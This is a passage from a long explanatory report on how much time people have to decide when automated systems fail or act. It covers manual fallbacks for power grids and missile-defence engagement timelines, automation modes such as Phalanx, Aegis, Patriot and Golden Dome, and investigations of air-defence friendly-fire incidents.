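Some equipment has no manual mode. The inverters at a solar farm turn direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid by switching electronic components on and off thousands of times a second. A technician can disconnect an inverter by hand but can't switch its components that fast. Large batteries also supply the grid through inverters, so they have the same limitation. As solar farms and batteries replace power stations that use turbines, a growing share of the electricity supply will depend on software whose work nobody can do by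 hand, and the realistic fallback will be spare controllers and clean copies of the software.

### Drills and what they cost

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators practise manual operation and routinely test their backups and standby systems. Tests can expose weaknesses that don't show on paper. There is little published evidence on how much drills shorten an outage, and Ukraine is only indirect support because its crews had learned from ordinary work rather than drills. Plans alone are weak evidence of readiness. In a review published in January 2016, American regulators found that all nine utilities they examined had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. According to E&E News, the report still contained 102 pages of ways to improve those plans.

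Rough costs are easier to estimate. Suppose eight operators at a small water plant each practise for two days a year, at $500 a day. Their wages for those days would total $8,000 a year. Hiring five more employees to cover one post around the clock, at $80,000 each, would cost $400,000 a year. A plant that can't afford the extra staff may still be able to afford the practice. The $8,000 doesn't account for the risk that a mistake while switching to manual control could interrupt the water supply. Operators can reduce this risk by practising at quiet times and on one part of the process first, though they will eventually need a full test to find hidden dependencies.

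### Would better digital security be enough?

Some specialists thought the interest in manual controls was a mistake. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward". He wanted utilities to use better patches and more secure code. Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told Power Magazine that today's grid is far more complex than the one analog devices used to control, and that he didn't know how anyone would insert such devices to block an attack. He expected unintended consequences, including for renewable energy and for schemes that adjust customers' demand to match supply.

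The Ukrainian attack gives these critics some support. The companies' remote connections appear to have lacked two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and the intruders had been inside for more than six months. Of the six compromised organisations that ICS-CERT's investigators visited, only one was following the recommended practices for monitoring its industrial networks, and it was not among the three that suffered blackouts. This is weak evidence, because two of the others also avoided blackouts without following the practices. But basic digital security might have prevented the whole incident for much less than the cost of keeping staff to run the grid by hand.

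Manning's objection is strong against rebuilding the whole grid with analog parts, which hardly anyone proposed, but weaker against keeping the handle on a breaker that already has one. Thomas's objection works only if utilities have to choose between digital security and manual controls. Digital security makes a successful attack less likely, and manual controls limit how long it lasts. A utility with a small budget does have to choose to some extent, and should probably begin with passwords and monitoring. But it should be slow to remove manual controls it already owns, because putting them back later would cost much more than keeping them.

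AI has made the disagreement more urgent. In 2026 Anthropic initially held back its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks in tests by the AI Security Institute. CSIS also published the 2015 paper that recalled Fred, but the newer article instead recommends closer coordination between agencies, faster sharing of information about threats, and AI systems that detect attacks. It proposes an operations centre where officials can meet in person if digital communications fail, but does not discuss running the utilities by hand.

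The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) focuses on the operators least likely to benefit from such measures. Since September, its volunteers have been working on ways to help small and rural utilities, hospitals and other services with little money for security. They think these organisations are unlikely to deploy AI-powered defences and may instead need more engineering and fewer connections. Among other things, they suggest a "Day Without Internet", in which an operator practises working by hand. The project runs until 10 December 2026 and will publish its findings afterwards.

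For a small water utility with three operators, following this advice is more realistic than installing an AI detection system that nobody on the staff could maintain. A one-day drill would soon reveal a missing key or an outdated instruction, but it would not show whether the three operators could run the plant for the three months described in the Australian guidance.

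## How much time does missile defence leave for a human decision?

The crews in Ukraine took several hours to close the breakers by hand, and most of their customers could wait. An air-defence crew has between a fraction of a second and about half an hour, depending on the incoming weapon and where along its path they try to stop it. The radar, the computer and the interceptor's flight use up most of that time, often leaving a person a few seconds to decide and sometimes none.

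### One engagement, step by step

An engagement starts when a radar *detects* something. A single echo could be a wave or a bird, so the computer *tracks* the object, calculating its speed and heading from successive positions. To *identify* it, the computer or the crew compares its speed, height and course with those of known aircraft and missiles, and may send a coded radio query that only friendly aircraft can answer. The crew or the computer then *decides* whether to fire, which weapon to use, and how many shots to take. The interceptor *launches* and *flies out* to meet the target. The radar then *assesses* whether anything is still coming, and if so the crew may be able to *fire again*.

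Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is quite close. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, a standard approximation gives

detection distance = 4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 km.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, would reach the ship 92 seconds later. At 900 metres a second it would take 31 seconds.

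The ship's interceptor needs part of that time to fly. If *v* is the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *t* the delay between detection and launch, the two meet at

distance from the ship = (27.6 km − *v*·*t*) × *u* ÷ (*u* + *v*).

The part in brackets is how far away the missile is when the interceptor launches. The fraction is the share of that distance the interceptor covers, which is half if both fly at 900 metres a second. The last column of the table assumes that the ship takes 5 seconds to detect that the first shot missed and launch another.

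| Delay before the first launch | First interception | Second interception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11.6 km | 3.5 km |
| 15 seconds | 7.1 km | 1.3 km |
| 25 seconds | 2.6 km | None, because the missile arrives first |

Every ten seconds spent deciding uses up 4.5 km of distance. If the crew wants to hit the missile at least 2 km away, so that less of the wreckage reaches the ship, the first interceptor has to leave within about 26 seconds. To allow a second shot at that distance, the first has to leave within about 12 seconds. The real limits are tighter, because the calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to pick up speed and assumes that the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon.

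Drivers in the laboratory needed about twelve seconds just to take in the traffic around them. A trained missile crew watching for an attack should be faster, but they would be confirming a judgement they had mostly made already, from the day's intelligence and the air traffic they had been following.

The second shot matters because interceptors often miss. If each has a 70% chance of hitting and the misses are unrelated, two shots raise the chance to 91%. A ship with no time for a second attempt could get the same 91% by firing two interceptors together, but it would always use two. A ship that has time to see the first result before firing again uses 1.3 on average. A slow decision therefore lets the missile get closer and also uses more interceptors, which matters if more missiles are on the way.

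Against the slower missile, the same interceptor launched after 25 seconds would still meet its target about 15 km out. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would provide more time. It could detect the missile from about 400 km, which gives more than seven minutes even at 900 metres a second. The ship would need a link to that aircraft and an interceptor that could use the aircraft's data to reach a target below the ship's horizon.

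### From grenades to intercontinental missiles

Other weapons leave very different amounts of time. The figures below for grenades, rockets and anti-ship missiles come from simple calculations, and the one for rockets ignores air resistance. The figures for intercontinental missiles come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

| Threat | Rough time | What a crew can do about the single shot |
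|---|---|---|
| Grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres, at 250 metres a second | 0.4 seconds to impact | Nothing |
| Anti-ship missile at 900 metres a second | 31 seconds from the horizon | At best, approve or veto |
| Rocket lobbed from 5 km away | 32 seconds in flight | Approve a recommendation |
| Intercontinental warhead re-entering the atmosphere | Less than a minute | At best, approve or veto |
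| Anti-ship missile at 300 metres a second | 92 seconds from the horizon | Approve a recommendation, perhaps after a brief check |
| Intercontinental missile while its engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Almost nothing, unless the defence gives up reach |
| Intercontinental warhead coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Consult, choose and possibly fire again |

Vehicle protection systems such as Israel's Trophy detect an incoming grenade by radar and fire small projectiles into its path. The crew can't take part because even the simplest human reaction would take more than half of the 0.4 seconds available. They decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, which also affects any soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

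By contrast, a missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. For most of that time its warhead would coast through space, where the American Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is supposed to hit it. Satellites and radars would report the launch within a minute, so people would have time to think, but they may not learn much in that time.

In space, a light balloon keeps pace with a heavy warhead. The American Physical Society found that the system can't reliably tell such decoys from warheads. The interceptor's own sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. A commander could study the track for a quarter of an hour and still not know which object to shoot at. Operators at Three Mile Island likewise had plenty of time, but a panel light misled them.

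The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. The United States has 44, enough for roughly nine to eleven objects. Firing, checking and firing again would save interceptors, but nobody has tested the system that way, and its sensors may not be able to confirm that a warhead has been destroyed. More shots also don't help if they all miss for the same reason. Reactor designers face this common-cause problem with identical computers.

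The warhead's final descent leaves even less time, about 30 seconds according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026). Interceptors for that stage must be close to what they protect, so defending a whole country would take a great many sites.

### What thirty seconds of thought would cost

A defence could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warhead. This is called boost-phase interception, and it leaves less time to act than any other defence against intercontinental missiles.

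The American Physical Society calculated how quickly a defence would have to intercept two North Korean missiles. Sensors could confirm the launch of the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 45 seconds after it happened. By 65 seconds, the computers would have calculated its course accurately enough to fire an interceptor. To protect the whole United States, the interceptor would have to arrive by about 260 seconds, which leaves 195 for its flight. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out much sooner. The study's companion note, *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), puts the interceptor's launch at 45 seconds and the hit by 145, which leaves only 100 seconds for its flight.

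Those timetables assume that interceptors launch "almost automatically", as soon as the computers have a solution. The study defines *decision time* as any pause after that. People or machines could use the pause to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile rather than another kind of rocket or a deliberate trick, and whether the defence is working.

A 30-second pause shortens the reach of a fast interceptor based on a ship or drone by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. In the study's example, the 135 km loss removes the last safe place from which such an interceptor could defend even the West Coast.

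Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of where to put ships, but they move around the Earth, so the defence needs enough of them to keep one within reach at all times. An interceptor with less time to fly covers a smaller area. That area depends on the square of its reach, so halving the reach roughly quadruples the number required.

| Attack | Interceptors in orbit, firing at once | Interceptors in orbit, with 30 seconds to decide |
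|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum numbers, because they assume that every interceptor works and leave out Alaska and the northern cities, which can be protected only by hitting the missile earlier. By the study's cost figures, the 1,500 extra interceptors in the second row would cost about $29 billion to $49 billion, or at least $1 billion for each second of decision time. Those figures use 2012 prices, and launches have become far cheaper since. According to the study, the total could fall by a factor of ten or more. Lower prices would not change the ratio between the two columns.

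Thirty seconds may not leave time for much human judgement. A duty officer could check that a second sensor shows the same thing, or that no space launch is scheduled, but could hardly work out anything new. Better sensors might use the same half minute more effectively by following the missile for longer and ruling out more false alarms. The American Physical Society also suggests that machine learning might shorten the time needed to estimate a missile's course, though nobody has measured by how much.

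A mistaken interceptor launch would do less harm than the retaliation Soviet leaders might have ordered in 1983, but would still be dangerous. Interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to meet it over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The Chinese and Russian governments would then also have only minutes to decide what the United States had fired at them.

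### Where the crew sits

The missile defence weapons now in service deal with short decision times by letting crews change how much the system can do without human approval. Crews can set the same equipment to wait for approval before firing or to fire automatically.

Phalanx is the simplest example. It is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, which the US Navy has used since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its computer checks whether a detected object is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the crew can adjust. It doesn't check whether the object is friendly.

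Phalanx starts precise tracking at about 8 km and fires at about 2 km. It can be set to fire by itself or to recommend firing and wait for approval. Against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to get ready after tracking starts, then under 7 seconds between the firing point and impact. At 900 metres a second, they have about 7 seconds and then 2. An officer who insists on approving each burst could perhaps stop the slower missile but would probably lose the ship to the faster one. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer *Gravely* shot down a missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

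Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, covers much longer distances and can guide many interceptors at once. Its crews write pre-authorised rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. An invented example would treat any unidentified object as hostile if it is within 30 km, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship. When an object fits a rule, the computer either recommends firing or fires unless somebody stops it, depending on the mode. Published accounts differ on the names and number of modes, but in all of them a captain can keep a rule inactive in busy peacetime waters and switch it on when an attack seems likely.

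Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the computer engages any target that meets its criteria. Crews have typically used the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, and required approval for aircraft, which leave more time and might have a friendly pilot on board. This division is sensible, but it depends on the computer classifying each target correctly. Crews have shot down friendly aircraft in both modes.

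Before any crew member acts, Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. People draw the defended zones beforehand. According to public accounts, an operator approves interceptor launches almost at once. Nobody has time to review the rockets the system ignores, so the operator checks only its decisions to fire. The system's makers and users claim that it stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* warns that success against simple short-range rockets is not evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work.

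American commanders also tell every crew how to treat unidentified objects. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at something they have identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold*, only in self-defence or on a direct order. The order can therefore determine whether a crew fires at an unidentified object, even with the same crew, radar and computer.

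After the order *cease fire*, crews launch nothing more at the target, but interceptors already in the air carry on. *Hold fire* is the emergency order, and it also requires crews to stop interceptors in flight if they can. On paper, the ability to give these orders puts a person on the loop of an automatic system, but in practice that depends on how much time there is. In the ship example, an interceptor launched after 5 seconds would hit its target about 13 seconds later, and a sailor would have to realise in that time that the computer had picked the wrong target. A 5-second veto window before launch would reduce the range by 2.25 km. When a gun fires at 2 km, there may be no chance to object, and the system is then in automatic mode even if it is described differently in its manual.

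### Golden Dome and the setting nobody has assigned

Golden Dome is the planned American defence against missiles of every kind, and would join existing radars and interceptors to new ones in orbit. President Trump ordered it on 27 January 2025 and asked for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). The plan therefore includes boost-phase defence, which leaves people the least time to decide. Stein and colleagues oppose the space-based interceptors as expensive and easy to get around.

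On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that its operators could move towards more and more automation as a threat accelerates. Aegis and Patriot have modes based on the same idea, which this programme applies to a whole country.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and accept that it needs automation. In a large attack, several interceptors might be able to reach each of hundreds of missiles, and nobody could approve every pairing. But they object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system may then take by itself. Someone also has to decide what happens when an object looks like both a launch and a piece of debris, or when an enemy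 has learned what moves the slider. An enemy who knew the trigger could fire cheap rockets to push the system into automatic mode, then let it waste its interceptors.

According to Defense Daily, Guetlein wants to let "the warfighter" choose the level of automation, "from none to fully automated". US Northern Command has set up Joint Task Force Gold to operate the system, according to Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say*, so someone in the task force or above it will presumably make that choice. It is still unclear what rank that person would hold, what evidence they would need, and whether they could delegate the choice to a computer.

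The peacetime setting is also poorly suited to the programme's own priorities. On 17 September Guetlein said that the first stage, due in 2028, would concentrate on attacks by rogue states and on "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A surprise attack would arrive while the system was still in its peacetime setting. It would be aimed at some of the people who might have to change that setting, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in around ten minutes. Unless the crew can approve shots fast enough without changing the setting, a pre-authorised rule has to cover the first minutes.

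Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's public sirens as a model. A radar detection can set them off within seconds with no person involved, because the authorities wrote the rules in advance and have practised them against thousands of real launches. The sirens are a good example of preparation, but they are an easier case because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception over China could start a crisis. The United States also lacks Israel's experience with thousands of real launches.

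The public record since September is mostly about equipment and money. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Pentagon had a "defined architecture", aimed for a first working capability by summer 2028, and planned to finish in 2035. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command-and-control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but few details are public. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) had reported in August that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Good links shorten every step of an engagement, but testing them doesn't settle who may authorise a shot. By early December, nobody appeared to have said publicly who changes the setting, or on what evidence.

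Another part of the Pentagon, the Defense Innovation Unit, asked companies in September for AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into warnings with a confidence score. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software must support people in the loop, people on the loop and fully automated use, and must produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. Five seconds is a quarter to a third of the 15 to 20 seconds that a boost-phase defence has between detecting a missile and its first chance to fire. A high confidence score can also be wrong, as in 1983, when the Soviet computer rated its false alarm as highly reliable.

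The Army has taken a more methodical approach, planning to define what human operators do at each terminal before adding AI and autonomy, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). A list of those tasks would show which require judgement and which are just key presses, and it would give whoever writes the rules specific tasks to assign.

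Officials still have some time to settle how long a human gets to decide, because the companies competing to build the space-based interceptors have passed only ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. But they can't wait until the hardware is finished, because decision time affects how many interceptors the country has to buy. Guetlein puts the whole programme at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that does everything in the order. At either price, a planner under pressure to save money could remove the 30 seconds allowed for a human decision, and few people outside the programme would notice.

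### What a fallback without software can do

Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes a key-operated switch on Aegis ships that disables the weapons in hardware. While the switch is off, no software error can launch a missile. The design resembles the hardwired backup at a nuclear plant.

A reactor is safer once it has shut down, but a ship that switches off its weapons during an attack is defenceless, so missile defence has no safe state while a missile is in the air. The switch can stop a computer from firing at the wrong target, but it doesn't help if the computer fails to fire. It also can't recall an interceptor that has already launched, because that requires a working radio link.

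People can also aim guns without a digital computer, and navies once did this on a large scale. In the Second World War, American destroyers aimed their guns with an analog computer of gears and cams that weighed over a tonne and calculated where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. But it handled one target at a time, needed a crew to feed it data, and dealt with aircraft much slower than today's missiles.

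A sailor aiming by eye at a modern missile has very little chance of hitting it. If the aim is off by a tenth of a degree, the shot misses by 1.7 metres at 1 km, which is several times the width of many anti-ship missiles. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers that kilometre in 1.1 seconds. Hand-aimed machine guns are still useful against small boats and slow drones, where a gunner can watch the splashes or tracers and correct the aim.

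Nobody could take over a missile interception by hand. A computer steers the main Aegis radar's beam by adjusting thousands of small elements, so there is no dish for anyone to turn. The interceptors that meet warheads in space destroy them by collision. If an interceptor's kill vehicle is 1.4 metres long and closes on the warhead at 10 km a second, the gap between them shrinks by the vehicle's own length in about a seventh of a millisecond. The vehicle has to make its last corrections by itself, because a person on the ground could not see the error in time.

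The remaining fallbacks don't try to reproduce what the computer does. A ship's crew can launch chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, by hand with only a rough idea of where the missile is. Phalanx is also a fallback of a sort. It uses software, but it has its own radar and computer and needs little from the ship beyond power and cooling water, so it may keep working after the main combat system has failed. On land the fallback is a shelter. In Sderot, an Israeli town beside Gaza, residents have 15 seconds to reach one after the siren, which is enough only because the town has shelters built close to homes.

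## What do air-defence accidents show about crews and automatic modes?

Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and their own side's jets, and have failed to fire at real attackers. Official investigators examined the accidents in the table below, so readers can compare what the equipment showed with what the crew believed.

| Incident | What the equipment reported | What the crew could have known | Time to decide | What investigators blamed |
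|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, 1987: Iraqi missiles hit an American frigate | An approaching jet, but not its missiles | The jet had turned towards the ship | Minutes before the missile launch, about two after it | The captain and his officers |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988: an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner | A climbing aircraft with a code that airliners use | The same, from their own screens | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Stress and misread data |
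| Patriot, March 2003: an American battery shot down a British Tornado | A missile homing on the battery's radar | Little, because it had no data link to headquarters | About a minute | Classification rules, training and identification equipment |
| Patriot, April 2003: an American battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | Unclear | Unclear | Identification equipment, isolation and a largely automatic way of operating |
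| Flight 752, 2020: an Iranian battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner | An aircraft approaching from the wrong direction | Airliners were still taking off nearby | Less than a minute | A misaligned radar and a shot without approval |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024: an American cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | An unknown aircraft | American jets were returning to land | Unclear | The captain's decision, poor training and poor teamwork |

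### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Iraq said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian tanker. The crew had watched the jet on radar for many minutes, but Iraqi jets often flew past and had not attacked an American ship before. The ship's radar never detected the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons.

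Setting the gun to fire automatically might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from ahead, where the ship's own structure probably blocked the gun's line of sight. The captain would have had to recognise the threat while the jet was still approaching, then turn the ship.

American commanders then stressed that crews did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging gunfire with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

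The Aegis computer had tracked the airliner correctly. The Pentagon first said the airliner was diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

The crew also misidentified the aircraft. Crews identify aircraft by sending coded radio queries, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The fact-checking site Snopes notes that every console showed a Mode III reply and none showed Mode II, although crew members remembered seeing a Mode II. An operator had probably left his cursor over the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

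The crew sent seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies but none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airline pilot was most likely to hear. They took the lack of a reply as another sign of hostility.

Equipment design contributed too. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens. They also suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw.

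The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away. At the airliner's speed, that gave him roughly another minute and a half. During that time he heard more reports that the aircraft was descending. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged from similar data that it was no threat.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) led to very little punishment. The Secretary of Defense approved its findings and ordered one officer's censure withdrawn. Officers on the *Stark* had lost their careers after failing to fire, but most of those who fired at the airliner kept theirs. A captain who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that firing was safer for him.

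### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed the aircraft's two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

Two accounts differ on how much the crew had to do, but in both someone could have stopped the shot. Breaking Defense describes the battery as firing automatically unless somebody overrode it, which would put the crew on the loop. The British Board of Inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

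The board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising standard threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not compare their picture with anyone else's. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

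After the deaths, the Army tried to put people firmly in control, but the change helped to cause the next accident. Commanders put the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. On 2 April, the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was already set to engage, and they fired. The missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

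The Army had made human approval depend on a switch whose effect the soldiers did not understand, and they thought an order that gave approval was only an order to prepare.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and, in its public summary, called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

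With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate produces a noticeable share of mistaken shots. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that considers only the one-in-20,000 rate will trust an alarm far too much.

Part of the problem was where the software came from. Hawley, whose work Breaking Defense draws on, traced much of it to Safeguard, an earlier American defence against nuclear missiles. Almost anything that Safeguard detected high in the atmosphere would have been hostile, and letting one warhead through could have killed millions. A simple rule shows why the same settings don't suit both jobs. If *P* is the chance that an object is an enemy missile, *M* the loss if a missile gets through, and *F* the loss from shooting down a friend, firing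 makes sense when

*P* × *M* > (1 − *P*) × *F*, or *P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the interceptor works and a nuclear warhead would do 10,000 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly jet, it makes sense to fire at anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a warhead. If the two losses were equal, the chance would have to exceed one in two. Neither the Army's leaders nor its Patriot crews understood how strongly the software was biased towards firing.

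The task force found three main shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Different air-defence systems shared too little data, so a Patriot battery could be left to rely largely on its own. The battery's procedures, displays and software also suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, sharing more data and letting operators control more of the system's actions.

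The investigators often lacked the data to identify exact causes, and did not claim to have explained everything. In a third incident, a person made the identification error. An American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### John Hawley and the untrained operator

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for 35 years, doubted that giving operators more control would be enough. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew does not know when to stop the system, even though it can.

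He also argued that more automation does not reduce the need for expertise. To recognise when the computer is wrong, operators need to know in detail how it classifies targets, and a short course on which buttons to press does not teach them that.

Boredom makes the crews' job harder. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had noted the same problem in industrial control rooms, where operators often have more time to respond.

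The Army reformed and lengthened operator training after 2003, though not enough to satisfy Hawley. Introducing shared data took much longer. The task force expected Patriot to merge into a new system called MEADS by about 2015, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. A different command system that combines data from several radars became operational only in 2023.

It is hard to say how much each change helped. American Patriot crews did not fight another campaign on that scale for many years, so the lack of similar shootdowns in that period is only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

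### A radar pointing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, a soldier operating a Tor short-range missile battery near Tehran fired twice at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. The airliner had just taken off from Tehran's international airport and was climbing away, but the soldier saw it as a target that seemed to be approaching from the southwest.

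According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, soldiers had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach his command centre. He fired the first missile less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, although his procedures did not allow him to fire without an order.

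The equipment worked as designed, but people had given it a wrong starting value. The operator still had reason to doubt that the aircraft was a cruise missile, because airliners were using the airport that morning and a cruise missile would normally fly much lower. A working telephone line might have saved the flight, since someone at the command centre could have checked the time and place against the day's departures.

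This inquiry deserves more caution than the others because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, had a separate team examine the evidence. The team found no sign that the attack was planned, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and for failures of command. It also criticised Iran's report for blaming one operator so heavily.

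### The *Gettysburg*, twenty years after Patriot

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, jets from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* were returning from operations against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which ran the carrier group's air defence, fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

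The crew thought the jets were Houthi cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing in several ways, and that the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been dropping out. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

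People could have made up for some of this. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted only two. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning that night's strikes, and many of the crew did not know when the jets would return. The watch was also changing as the jets came back.

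Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that at 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

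The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the decision strongly enough. It doesn't mention the identification equipment, so someone who read only the summary would think the failure was almost entirely human.

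Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Defense Science Board had asked for better identification and shared data nearly twenty years earlier, and both were among the things that failed.

### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

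The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has added at least two cases. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on the morning of 2 March, local time. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not say what kind of weapon had hit the aircraft.

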